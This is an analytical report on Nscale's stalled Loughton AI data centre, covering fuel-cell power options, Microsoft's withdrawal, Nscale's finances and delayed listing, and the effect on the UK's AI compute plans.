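A fuel cell releases as much carbon dioxide as a boiler for each unit of gas it uses. Data Centre Review wrote that the process avoids "the emissions typically associated with burning the fuel", which is true of soot and nearly true of nitrogen oxides but not of carbon dioxide. A fuel cell can reduce carbon emissions only by generating more electricity from the same amount of gas.

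### How many units, and how quickly

Bloom Energy's *325 kW Energy Server* (2026) describes a unit 9 metres long, 1.3 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, weighing 13 tonnes. Nscale would need 154 of them for 50MW if each delivered its full rated output.

The fuel cells may deliver less than their rated output. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* found that Bloom's metered American units typically produced 80 to 90% of their rated output, below the 95% Bloom had previously cited. Hunterbrook has links to an investment fund, so it may have a financial interest in the finding, but a careful buyer would still allow for lower output.

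| Share of rated output delivered | Units for 50MW | Rated capacity | Ground covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 154 | 50MW | 1,800 square metres |
| 90% | 171 | 56MW | 2,000 square metres |
| 80% | 193 | 63MW | 2,260 square metres |

The areas leave out pipes, transformers and the gaps that engineers need between units. Even without these, 1,800 square metres is nearly a third of the footprint of the three-storey building Alandale first proposed, assuming its floors were the same size. Nscale would have to find that space on a plot where it has already enlarged the building.

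Fuel cells are quick to install. Fortune (2025) explained that they could bring power to data centres in months, because buyers avoid both the grid queue and the backlog of gas turbine orders. In July 2025 Bloom Energy promised the American cloud company Oracle enough power for an entire data centre within 90 days, and Converge Digest reported that one Oracle installation took 55 days. Those times probably cover only the installation, and at Loughton Nscale would also need a gas supply and several permissions.

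### A year at 50MW

The example below assumes that the site, including its cooling, draws a constant 50MW all year. It uses the 54% average lifetime efficiency from Bloom Energy's brochure (2025). New units are up to 65% efficient, and old ones fall to about 53%.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced | 50MW × 8,760 hours | 438,000MWh |
| Gas consumed, by Bloom's measure | 438,000MWh ÷ 0.54 | 811,000MWh |
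| Gas consumed, as a British supplier would bill it | 811,000MWh ÷ 0.903 | 898,000MWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 438,000MWh × 371kg | 162,000 tonnes |

The two gas figures describe the same quantity of gas but differ because Bloom ignores the heat that escapes in water vapour, while British suppliers count it. The 371kg per megawatt-hour is within Bloom's published range of 308 to 378kg and corresponds to 54% efficiency. With brand-new units, the yearly total would be about 135,000 tonnes. None of these figures includes methane that leaks before the gas reaches the site.

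Running at 90MW would raise emissions to about 292,000 tonnes. A site that used an average of 90% of its 50MW would emit about 146,000 tonnes.

### What the electricity would cost

No price for Loughton is public, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions. Generating one megawatt-hour of electricity takes about 2.05 megawatt-hours of gas. If Nscale paid £30 per megawatt-hour for gas, the fuel would cost about £62 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and each £10 increase in the gas price would add about £20.

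The fuel cells cost extra, and how much depends on how long Nscale keeps them. If they cost £2.5m per megawatt to buy and install, and Nscale borrows at 10%, spreading the cost over 15 years would add about £38 per megawatt-hour, and spreading it over five would add about £75. The total would be roughly £100 or £137, before maintenance and any carbon charges.

Gas power stations often set Britain's wholesale electricity price, and they need about as much gas per megawatt-hour as Bloom's units do. At those times, Nscale's fuel cost per megawatt-hour would be close to the wholesale price. A company on the grid also pays network charges and levies. Fuel cells would save Nscale money only if the charges it avoided came to more than £38 or £75 per megawatt-hour, plus the cost of maintenance.

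At £137 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost £60m. On the earlier estimates, Microsoft's rent would have left Nscale about £100m a year after paying for the machines. Nscale could have paid the power bill from that, leaving only about £40m a year for staff, the building and interest.

### Gas, permissions and neighbours

**The gas supply.** Loughton's fuel cells would use about 100MW of gas continuously, which over a year is enough to heat about 76,000 homes. Developers can connect to either the national gas network or a local one, according to a guide to on-site power by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026). A connection usually takes six to 24 months, according to New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025*. That figure comes from the gas networks' trade body, which has an interest in making gas look easy, but even two years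 is probably less time than Nscale needs to construct the building. Nobody has reported whether the mains near Langston Road have enough spare capacity.

The district council gave permission for a data centre, and the published summaries of the plans do not mention a power station. Nscale would probably need a new application, which would give the town council and residents another chance to object. In England, ministers decide on gas-fired power stations of more than 50MW, and councils decide on smaller ones. If officials treated fuel cells the same way, 153 units would fall just below the limit, and adding even one spare would cross it.

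Nscale might need an environmental permit to generate power at Loughton. The Environment Agency regulates large combustion plants, generally those that take in 50MW or more of fuel. Loughton's fuel cells would take in twice that, but they do not burn their main gas supply, so Nscale would have to ask the agency how the rules apply. Gas engines or turbines of this size would clearly need a permit.

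**Air quality and noise.** Fuel cells have an advantage here. At the rate in Bloom's brochure, the whole installation would emit roughly half a tonne of nitrogen oxides a year, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists no particulate emissions. That should greatly reduce the concern about nitrogen in Epping Forest, which would be much harder to address if Nscale chose engines. Bloom says one unit produces less than 65 decibels at three metres, about as loud as conversation. More than 150 units together would be louder, and the town council has already asked for assurances about noise.

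A data centre on the grid starts its generators when the grid fails, but one that makes its own power needs another backup. Losing one of 154 units would cut Nscale's supply by less than 1%, so a modest number of spares would cover ordinary faults. But if the gas supply failed, Nscale would still need diesel generators or another source, and regular use of diesel would undo some of the benefit to local air quality.

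Using gas would make it hard for Nscale to present Loughton as a clean site or give the town council the renewable energy commitments it wanted. Nscale's Norwegian data centre at Glomfjord runs on hydroelectricity, and Computer Weekly reported plans for geothermal and hydroelectric power in Iceland. Nscale could buy biomethane, which is made from organic material such as food waste. World Pipelines' *Data centre gas connections enquiries surge amid electricity grid queues* mentions it as an option for data centres. The fuel cells would still emit carbon dioxide, but plants would have recently taken most of that carbon from the air. Nscale would have to buy a very large amount of biomethane to meet Loughton's need for 898,000MWh a year.

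None of these obstacles looks enough to rule out on-site power by itself. Planning seems the most likely to cause a long delay, because local opponents are already organised and a gas plant would give them another reason to object.

### Who has done it already

The Next Web reported that more than 100 UK data centre projects were considering gas power while they waited for grid connections. The number appears to come from the gas networks, which counted 113 enquiries over 2024 and 2025. New Power noted that some enquiries were speculative and that one project could account for several. The networks were processing 46 applications and had secured connections for seven. Those seven have a combined capacity of 15.4 terawatt-hours, or an average of about 2.2 each. Loughton's 0.9 would be less than half that average. World Pipelines reported that Ireland had recently opened Europe's first gas-connected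 data centre.

Fuel cells have a longer record in data centres, though mostly on a smaller scale. Data Centre Review wrote that Bloom had installed them at a data centre in Manchester and had a deal to supply 19 sites belonging to the data centre operator Equinix. Oracle has since expanded its agreement with Bloom to as much as 2.8GW, according to Converge Digest. But the largest sites Hunterbrook could find in Bloom's disclosures were two 40MW plants in South Korea. Loughton, at 50MW, would be bigger than either, and it would probably have no grid connection large enough to serve as a useful backup.

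Nscale could also buy fuel cells from another supplier. *Centrica and Delta launch scalable off‑grid fuel cell power solution* (Alsop, 2026) describes a partnership between the British energy company Centrica and the manufacturer Delta Electronics to offer solid-oxide fuel cells to data centres in the UK and Europe.

Nscale has committed to on-site power elsewhere. In March 2026 it announced the purchase of a campus in West Virginia with its own local electricity network, and set up an energy division in Houston. In the release, carried by the news agency AAP, Nscale said it expected the first 2 gigawatts there by the first half of 2028. That is forty times the capacity of Loughton's first stage. On-site power is easier to develop in America, with cheap gas and 2,250 acres, than on Langston Road, but Nscale should at least have the expertise.

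### A bridge to the grid

The best argument for gas at Loughton is that it would be temporary. Nscale could run the site on fuel cells until the grid connection arrived, then keep them for backup or for winter evenings, when demand on the grid is highest. Because the units are modular, Nscale might also move some to another site.

How well fuel cells would work as a temporary supply depends on how long a finished building would wait for the grid, which could be 5 to 47 months on the dates used earlier. They would emit about 68,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 5 months and 636,000 in 47. Five months of use would hardly justify buying them, and although 47 months might, the temporary supply would then last for most of the first chips' working life.

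The government wants clean sources to supply at least 95% of Britain's electricity by 2030. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, gives the corresponding aim as 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Fuel cells at Loughton would emit 371 grams, more than seven times as much. The Next Web cited a forecast that Britain would reach only about 83% clean power. If gas-fired power stations supplied the other 17%, the grid would average about 68 grams, less than a fifth of what the fuel cells would emit.

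Nscale's defenders could argue that Bloom's fuel cells should be compared with gas-fired power stations rather than with the grid average. When the grid has no spare wind or nuclear power, a gas-fired station has to generate more electricity to supply a new data centre. Gabbatiss assumes that such a station emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than Bloom's units. At those times, it makes almost no difference to the climate whether Loughton uses the grid or its own gas. The argument weakens as Britain builds more clean power, because the grid would more often have low-carbon electricity to spare while the fuel cells would still use gas.

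At 50MW, Loughton would use about 0.14% of Britain's average electricity demand, too little to endanger the target alone, but the precedent is more worrying. In 2025 DSIT estimated that all of Britain's AI computing, 11.2 gigawatts of it, would cause at most 142,000 tonnes of emissions in 2035. Loughton's first stage would exceed that if it ran on gas for a year. DSIT removed the estimate from its website after Gabbatiss asked about it, and said it was updating the analysis. A government spokesperson told Gabbatiss that AI Growth Zones support building where clean power is available, which does not help a site outside the zones.

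The Data Centre Covenant permits some gas power, but Nscale would need to persuade ministers that Loughton is one of the "exceptionally strategic" projects allowed to generate their own power.

### What Nscale has said since October

Nscale discussed the subject again on 18 and 19 October 2026, when the news about Microsoft came out. It said it was looking into other ways to power Loughton, "in addition to other expansion sites in the UK", according to *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), an AFP report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

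The wording is ambiguous. Nscale may have been looking for power at several British sites, or for both power at Loughton and other sites. Dina read it the second way, writing that the company was considering other UK locations. A different site could give Nscale a British data centre sooner, but it would not help the Loughton project.

Nscale did not mention Bloom in the statement or specify a fuel, capacity, date or alternative location. Three months after the first reports of the talks, it still said it was exploring on-site power.

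## Why Microsoft left, and what that does to the site and to Nscale

Loughton still had no source of power when Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had named for the site, pulled out. The Telegraph reported the withdrawal on 18 October 2026. It gave no reason and Microsoft did not comment, Dina wrote. Reuters did not report a reason either, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

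Nscale did not dispute the news. A spokesman told the Telegraph that the relationship with Microsoft "remains strong and long-term" and that the grid problem had "no impact on our other contracts". Nscale said it was still committed to the site and was seeking an earlier grid connection and considering on-site generation. Neither the date of Microsoft's decision nor the terms of its departure are publicly known.

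Many headlines gave power as the cause anyway. TechRadar put "over power supply concerns" in the headline of *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). The page title of Eastern Eye's *Why Microsoft Is Abandoning Plans for a UK AI Data Centre* (2026) includes "Over Power Shortages", and Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI data center problem isn't AI, it's electricity* also blamed the power supply. But DCD called the data centre "delayed" without linking the delay to Microsoft's decision.

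The headline writers inferred that Microsoft had left because the site had no early prospect of grid power. Nscale's spokesman encouraged the inference by mentioning the grid in a statement about Microsoft, but did not say it was the reason Microsoft left. Nscale had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it was about to sell shares and losing a customer to a grid shortage looks better to investors than losing one through its own mistakes.

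### The power date

The wait for power is still the most natural explanation. Microsoft rents from Nscale mainly to get computing capacity quickly, and waiting until the 2030s defeats that purpose. If the Loughton contract was for five years, like the one at Narvik, and had started in April 2027, it would have ended in March 2032. If power had arrived at the start of 2030, Microsoft would have had the computer for little more than two of those years. The companies could have delayed the whole term, but by then the planned chips would have been several years old, so they would have had to agree on new hardware and probably a new price.

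The timing also fits this explanation. The 2030s date became public on 29 September, 19 days before the Telegraph's report about Microsoft. Microsoft had almost certainly known of some delay since July, when the press first reported it. If the explanation is right, Microsoft was willing to accept a shorter delay but not one of three years or more.

There was probably little either company could do to speed up the grid work. UK Power Networks would not comment on individual projects, but it told the Guardian that many data centres were waiting for work on the wider transmission network, EconoTimes reported.

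However, the grid connection date alone did not rule out an earlier opening, because Nscale was still looking into on-site power when Microsoft left. Microsoft may have doubted that on-site power would work, or objected to the cost or the emissions.

Two documents would test this explanation: the network company's letter giving the 2030s date, and Microsoft's notice that it was leaving. If Microsoft gave notice first, the date in the letter cannot have been the reason.

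### A missed deadline

Microsoft may have left because Nscale was going to deliver late, whatever the cause of the delay. Nscale's largest contract, to supply Anthropic with computing in West Virginia, lets Anthropic end the agreement if Nscale fails to raise the money or to bring the project into service on time, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网).

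Construction at Loughton was so far behind that the site was going to be late even with full grid power. That may be why Microsoft left, but it left in October 2026, before the promised delivery date of the first quarter of 2027. To leave over the delay that early, Microsoft would have needed an earlier milestone, such as a date for starting construction, or a right to end the contract once delay was certain. The two companies could also have agreed to end the contract.

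The power date and the deadline could both explain Microsoft's exit, because a late grid connection could have made Nscale miss a deadline and so given Microsoft the right to leave. But if Nscale missed a construction milestone for other reasons, it bears much more of the blame. Contracts often excuse a builder for events outside its control, so it also matters whether this one covered grid delays.

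Only the lease would settle the matter. American rules generally require a company that sells shares to file its most important contracts, often with the prices removed. But the earlier estimate of $2.7bn would make Loughton less than 3% of Nscale's contracted sales, so the lease may have been too small to require filing.

### What late delivery costs a builder

Rent at Loughton would have come to $2.7bn over five years, so each month of delay would have postponed about $45m. Nscale would have lost more if it had already bought the machines, which would have cost roughly £1.5bn. Borrowing that at 10% would have added about £12.5m a month in interest while the machines stood idle, and they would have lost value as Nvidia released newer ones. There is no sign that Nscale took delivery of any chips for Loughton, so it probably avoided these extra losses.

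Losing the customer altogether would cost far more. The Anthropic contract is worth up to $44.6bn over six years, an average of about $620m a month. If Anthropic ended it because of a delay, Nscale could be left with a partly built campus, the debt it took on for construction, and no rent with which to repay it.

### Demand that moved elsewhere

Microsoft may have had less need for Loughton because Nscale was offering it much more capacity in other countries. In August, Data Centre Review reported that Nscale had agreed to install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal, where the October 2025 plan had only 12,600. Even if the new chips replace those, the increase is more than twice the size of Loughton's first stage. Microsoft had also signed the letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia, 27 times Loughton's initial 50MW.

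These deals explain how Microsoft could manage without Loughton better than they explain why it left. Azure was short of computing capacity, so Microsoft would normally have wanted the new sites as well as Loughton. Chips in Portugal also cannot serve a British customer that insists on keeping its data in the UK. A contract amendment that moved Loughton's order to Sines would be strong evidence that Microsoft left because of these deals. If Microsoft instead leased similar capacity elsewhere in Britain, that would suggest it still wanted a British site, but not Loughton.

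### Doubts about Nscale

Microsoft could also have lost confidence in Nscale as a supplier, because Nscale was losing a great deal of money, had not started building at Loughton and was running late at one of its own sites in Norway.

But Microsoft's remaining contracts with Nscale count against this. They are worth many times more than Loughton, and there are no reports that Microsoft has tried to leave them. A customer that thought Nscale incapable would have been more worried about those contracts. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft cannot leave a binding contract just because it is nervous, and it may have left Loughton first because it could.

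The West Virginia letter of intent is a better test, because such letters usually don't bind either side. If Microsoft signs a firm contract, that would indicate that it still trusts Nscale to build, while letting the letter lapse would make the case that it has doubts much stronger. Microsoft's internal assessment of Nscale would settle the question, but Microsoft is unlikely to publish it.

The power date is the most likely root cause of Microsoft's departure, and a clause about late delivery is the most likely way it got out of the deal. The other sites made it easier for Microsoft to leave. Doubts about Nscale may have contributed, but no public evidence shows that they were decisive.

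### What Nscale can do with the site

Nscale now has planning permission for a large data centre in Loughton, but no publicly named customer and no early date for power. It has several options, some of which can be combined.

**Nscale could wait for the grid.** This costs least at first, but Nscale would have to keep its rights to the land, its place in the connection queue and its planning permission. In England, a developer with outline permission normally has to start work within two years of the council approving the final details. If Epping Forest District Council approved these in 2026, the deadline would fall in 2028, well before the power arrives. A small amount of work, such as digging a foundation trench, can be enough to stop the permission from expiring, but Nscale would first have to meet conditions such as the one on archaeology.

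Ofgem's proposed commitment fee would make waiting more expensive, and the proposed test of likely demand is harder to pass without Microsoft.

**Nscale could build something smaller**, if UK Power Networks can supply part of the power early. 10MW could run about 4,600 GPUs, which would bring in around $110m a year at the Narvik price. Nscale's planned British cloud service with Nvidia needs the same number, so Nscale may already have a use for a site of this size. But the approved building is much too big for 10MW. Nscale would have to pay for mostly empty space, build in stages or ask the council to approve another design.

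**Nscale could generate power on site.** Fuel cells could probably supply the full 50MW sooner than the grid, if Nscale got the gas connection and approvals for them. But Nscale would have to find a new customer first, because lenders are unlikely to finance both the power plant and the computers unless someone has committed to paying rent. A customer in a hurry might accept the cost of on-site power, but Microsoft has apparently declined to wait for it.

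**Nscale could sell the site.** A buyer would get permission for a larger building than the one approved in 2024 and perhaps a place in the connection queue. It would also have to wait for power, which lowers the price. If Nscale holds only an option to buy the land, it may be able to sell that instead. Land on an industrial estate at the edge of London has other uses, so a buyer might not build a data centre.

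**Nscale could install the chips elsewhere.** Most of the money for Loughton was for machines it could use at another site. Nscale has probably not received the chips, so it would only have to change the delivery address or assign the order to another project.

Nscale's lenders might have a say in this. In February 2026 Nscale arranged a $1.4bn loan, secured on GPUs, to buy equipment for sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. Milbank did not say whether the British site is Loughton. Companies draw this type of loan in stages, so Nscale may never have borrowed the British part. But if the lenders tied that part to Microsoft's contract, Nscale would probably need their consent to spend it on something else.

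Using the chips elsewhere while waiting at Loughton is the cheapest combination, and probably the most likely unless Nscale finds a customer willing to pay for on-site power. It would protect Nscale's business better than it would protect the plan for Essex.

### Revenue, losses and debt

Nscale's finances determine how long it can hold an idle site. They became public in its S-1 of September 2026, which it amended on 12 November.

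Rijo found that Nscale's revenue rose from $10.4m in the first half of 2025 to $140.6m in the first half of 2026, when it lost $1.02bn. Its direct cost of providing services in that half, before depreciation, was $189.6m, which was $49m more than its revenue. The rest of the loss came from other costs, some of which may have been accounting charges that used no cash.

Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reported that Nscale had preliminary revenue of $307.5m and a net loss of $1.69bn for the first nine months of 2026. That puts its third-quarter revenue at about $167m and its net loss for the quarter at about $670m. It lost about four dollars for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from more than seven in the first half.

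Nscale's debt grew even faster than its revenue, from $78.9m at the end of 2025 to $137.4m at the end of June and $5.5bn at the end of September. Much of the increase may have come from a September financing of more than $3bn in convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. If Nscale paid 7% on the whole $5.5bn, the interest would be about $385m a year, well over half of its annualised third-quarter revenue. The actual rate could be quite different, especially on the convertible debt.

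Nvidia provided $2bn of the convertible financing, twice what Nscale had disclosed in its first filing. It was already a shareholder and Nscale's main chip supplier, but it has not promised Nscale better prices or priority for new chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day Nscale filed its amendment. Dina cited a report in The Information that venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals as a result. That could make it harder for Nscale to raise more money from Nvidia.

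### Sales that depend on two customers

Nscale's case to investors rests on future sales. Its filings give the total value of its customer contracts over their full terms and, separately, the value of those that are "active", which presumably means service has begun.

| Date | Active | Active and signed | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5bn | $38.0bn | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6bn | $103.4bn | 2.5% |
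| 12 November 2026 | $6.4bn | $105.8bn | 6.0% |

Rijo puts Nscale's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic at up to $88.4bn, or about 85% of the August total. Anthropic's are worth up to $44.6bn, which leaves up to $43.8bn for Microsoft. Losing either customer would cut Nscale's contracted sales by about two-fifths.

The totals combine all of Nscale's sites, so they do not show what Loughton was worth or whether Nscale still counted it in September. At an estimated $2.7bn, Loughton would have been about 6% of Microsoft's share, which fits the "minor contract" that Aker's chief executive described.

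The total also rose by $2.4bn between the end of August and mid-November, even though Microsoft left during that time. If the August figure included Loughton, Nscale must have added about $5.1bn of other business. If it did not, Nscale had left the site out of its sales a month and a half before the public learned that Microsoft had gone. Neither possibility suggests that Loughton was essential to the company.

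### Whether the other contracts are safe

Nscale's claim that the trouble at Loughton had "no impact" on its other contracts is probably true of those contracts' terms. Computer Weekly described Loughton as a separate deal from the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, so losing it should not change what was agreed for Texas, Narvik or Sines. Lenders also still had confidence in other projects in August, when Nscale (2026) announced loans for Texas and North Carolina. Both loans received investment-grade credit ratings, meaning the rating agency thought default fairly unlikely.

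The delay in northern Norway is more awkward for Nscale, because a grid shortage in London cannot explain it. Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord was six months behind schedule in October, with only 6.4MW of a planned 30MW running. Glomfjord is Nscale's oldest important site, and if the company has trouble expanding there, it may find new sites harder still. The delay does not show that Nscale's project for Microsoft is late, because that is at a different site, Narvik.

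In September, The Information criticised Nscale more broadly, calling it a "puny, relatively new entrant" whose unbuilt data centres weakened its case to investors. The criticism was well founded. Few of Nscale's chips were running, and about two-thirds of those running or under contract (194,000) were of the new Vera Rubin generation, according to The Next Web.

Nscale can answer that any fast-growing builder signs contracts long before it opens the buildings. Its active contracts also grew by $3.8bn between the end of August and 12 November, or about 32,000 GPUs at the Narvik price. If "active" means that service has begun, Nscale brought a lot of computing into use that autumn, which weakens the suggestion that it cannot build. However, 94% of its contracted sales were not yet active.

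Most of the risk is now in West Virginia. TheEnergyMag pointed out that some of the contracted revenue there depends on buildings and equipment that Nscale is still developing. Nscale has to raise at least $30bn to build the Anthropic project there. The share sale was meant to bring in up to $3bn, so Nscale would have to find most of the money elsewhere, largely from lenders. Anthropic can leave if the money or the computers arrive too late.

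Loughton could still affect Nscale's other contracts because Nscale needs to raise money. It has no legal connection with West Virginia, but lenders considering a $30bn project will look at how Nscale has handled smaller ones, including the Essex site, which lost its customer, and a site in Norway that is half a year late.

### Where the share sale stands

When Nscale filed its S-1, it planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange, and in mid-October it still hoped to list that month. After Microsoft withdrew, Wheatley wrote that the share sale could be at risk. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering postponing the $35bn listing until 2027, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026).

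By early December the delay to Nscale's listing was much firmer. The company was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, according to the 东方财富网 report on the Anthropic contract. People familiar with the plans said the date could still change and might come sooner.

Investors have also resisted the price Nscale wanted. Its managers had hoped for a valuation of more than $30bn, but investors suggested $16bn to $19bn. That is only $1.4bn to $4.4bn more than the $14.6bn at which investors valued the company in March 2026, before the Anthropic deal. Investors were therefore adding little for a contract worth up to $44.6bn that Nscale cannot yet pay to fulfil.

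It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Loughton. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributed the delay to weaker confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in countries including the UK and Norway. Confidence began falling before the news about Microsoft. Shares in CoreWeave fell 25% in the week before the Telegraph's report, and the Australian company Firmus had already cancelled its listing for lack of support. Nscale would probably have struggled to get $35bn that autumn even if Microsoft had stayed at Loughton.

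The postponement leaves Nscale short of money. The company had said that its existing resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it warned that it would need more funding during the next year. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete.

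## How much the UK's AI plans lose

Nscale can protect most of its business by sending Loughton's chips to another country, but Britain would then lose the computer. The loss in megawatts is small, because Loughton's first stage would have added only about 2.5% to the country's data centre capacity. The loss is much larger relative to the package that Nscale and ministers announced in September 2025. Stargate UK, the biggest part of that package, had stalled six months before the news about Loughton. Deccan Chronicle reported that Microsoft confirmed its exit on 19 October, the day after the Telegraph's story.

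### What became of the 58,640 GPUs

Some parts of Nscale's pledge were much firmer than others. Microsoft had committed to Loughton, whereas OpenAI had agreed only to consider renting some of the chips in Stargate UK. The smallest part was for DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for offering its chips to developers.

| Part of the pledge | GPUs | Share | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 23,040 | 39% | None installed; no named customer; grid power expected in the 2030s |
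| Stargate UK | Up to 31,000 | 53% | Paused since April 2026; OpenAI did not lease the first 8,000 |
| Nvidia's cloud service | 4,600 | 8% | Unclear |

Loughton and Stargate UK together account for 54,040 GPUs, so 92% of the pledge has stalled. The stalled GPUs are 45% of the 120,000 that ministers had expected Nvidia and its partners to install in Britain.

Nscale gave no site or date for the 4,600 GPUs in Nvidia's service, and it is unclear whether any are running. They should be the easiest to deliver. They would fill 64 racks and need about 10MW at Loughton's power use per GPU, so Nscale could rent space for them in a data centre that already has power.

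The 92% figure is somewhat too high, because it includes 23,000 Stargate UK GPUs that were never more than a possibility. OpenAI planned to explore taking 8,000 at first, with "the potential to scale" to 31,000 over time. Without those 23,000, Nscale's pledge comes to 35,640 GPUs, and Loughton makes up 65% of it.

### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build large data centres, mainly in the United States. The British version was meant to run OpenAI's models on chips in the UK, especially for customers with sensitive data. Its best-known site was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, inside the North East's AI Growth Zone.

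The project was based on a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Such documents record what the parties intend to do, usually without binding them to do it. OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April, nine days after the end of the quarter in which it was to consider taking the first 8,000 GPUs. The business news site Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone ahead with the lease.

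OpenAI said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Reuters, *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified the regulation as Britain's rules on AI and copyright, and said OpenAI gave no timeline for a restart.

Copyright is the weaker of the two reasons. The dispute is mostly about whether companies may train models on other people's work without permission, whereas OpenAI planned to use Stargate UK to run models for British customers. Unsettled rules had little to do with that use, though they might discourage a company from investing in a country generally.

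The complaint about electricity has more behind it. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and more than in other European markets. A rough calculation shows how much this could have mattered for the first 8,000 GPUs, if they used as much power as Loughton's:

| | Britain | United States |
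|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 152,000MWh | 152,000MWh |
| Illustrative price per MWh | £150 | £37.50 |
| Yearly electricity bill | £23m | £6m |
| Chips, building and equipment, spread over five years | £147m a year | £147m a year |
| Total | £170m a year | £153m a year |

The equipment costs use the earlier estimate of £92,000 per GPU, and the British electricity price is an assumption. On these figures, moving to America would save about a tenth of the total. That is enough to make a company prefer an American site, but probably not enough to deter one that badly wanted computers in Britain.

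The government's electricity discount for the North East would have made little difference. At up to £14 per megawatt-hour, it would have saved about £2m a year on 8,000 GPUs, an eighth of the cost gap with America in this example. It was also not due to start until April 2027, a year after OpenAI had planned to take the chips.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. It was reining in its spending before a planned share sale, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported that OpenAI was not planning to expand its main Stargate site in Texas and had closed its AI video app. British electricity prices cannot explain the Texas decision, so OpenAI was most likely cutting back everywhere. Britain was probably an easy place to cut because OpenAI had made no binding commitment there and power was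 expensive.

### How firm Stargate UK had been

In July 2026 the Guardian returned to the subject, reporting that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park (Stan 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). This is less damning than it sounds, because Nscale was to provide the computers, and a company that is only exploring whether to rent them has little need to inspect the land.

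According to IT之家's summary of the investigation, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), people familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that officials had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI just before Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025 and asked them to put the project at Cobalt Park. One said the government needed a major announcement. Another said the government had practically forced Nscale to take part and that the project never had a real chance.

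These sources are anonymous, and the last one's account is convenient for Nscale. Documents released under freedom of information law support part of it, showing no meetings between either company and the North Tyneside authorities. Nvidia first met the regional authority responsible for the site in February 2026, five months after the announcement. Nscale replied that one of its senior executives had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the executive met any officials there.

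When the Guardian asked about the visit, OpenAI repeated its April statement that it continued to explore Stargate UK. The project is formally on hold, but OpenAI has no lease to resume, so a restart would mean negotiating most of the deal from the beginning.

The government had also advertised £30bn of potential investment in the North East zone. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT has since explained that £20bn of this was an estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that obtained the explanation. The other £10bn matches the cost of the Blyth campus. Ministers may have dropped the £20bn estimate by January 2026, when they gave a total of £28.2bn for all five zones, less than they had advertised for the North East alone.

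The explanation implies that DSIT thought the North East had electricity available for data centres. If so, faster grid connections would have helped only one of Nscale's two largest British projects, Loughton, which had a customer but no power. Stargate UK had a site in an area with power, but no customer was willing to sign.

### Loughton's share of national capacity

Clark and colleagues put the UK's data centre capacity at about 2GW in November 2026, while Electric Insights gave 2.4GW. The government wants 6GW by 2030.

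| | Total | Loughton at 50MW | Loughton at 90MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity, lower estimate | 2GW | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Present capacity, higher estimate | 2.4GW | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Extra capacity needed by 2030 | 4GW | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Government's 2030 target | 6GW | 0.8% | 1.5% |

To add 4GW in the four years from 2027 to 2030, the industry would have to open another 50MW every 18 days. By that measure, losing Loughton's first stage sets the national plan back by less than three weeks. At Loughton's rate of power use per GPU, all 58,640 of Nscale's GPUs would have needed about 127MW, only 2% of the target.

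Loughton would have been a much larger share of Britain's AI computing than of its total data centre capacity, so megawatts understate the loss in this respect. Most existing data centres do ordinary work, such as storing files and running websites, and few could house racks as dense as those Nscale had planned. Nobody publishes a reliable national count of AI chips, so Loughton's share of AI computing is unknown.

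Loughton would also have been an unusually large site. Britain has around 450 large data centres, according to *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from POST, Parliament's science office. If they share 2GW, they average about 4.4MW each, and Loughton's first stage would have needed as much power as eleven average sites.

### Projects that are going ahead

Other companies are still building in Britain, and some of their sites are much further along than Loughton ever was.

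| Project | Location | Progress | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centre | Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | Opened in September 2025 | In use |
| Microsoft's data centre | Acton, west London | Nearing completion | Very probably secured |
| Microsoft's data centre | Newport, South Wales | Nearing completion | Very probably secured |
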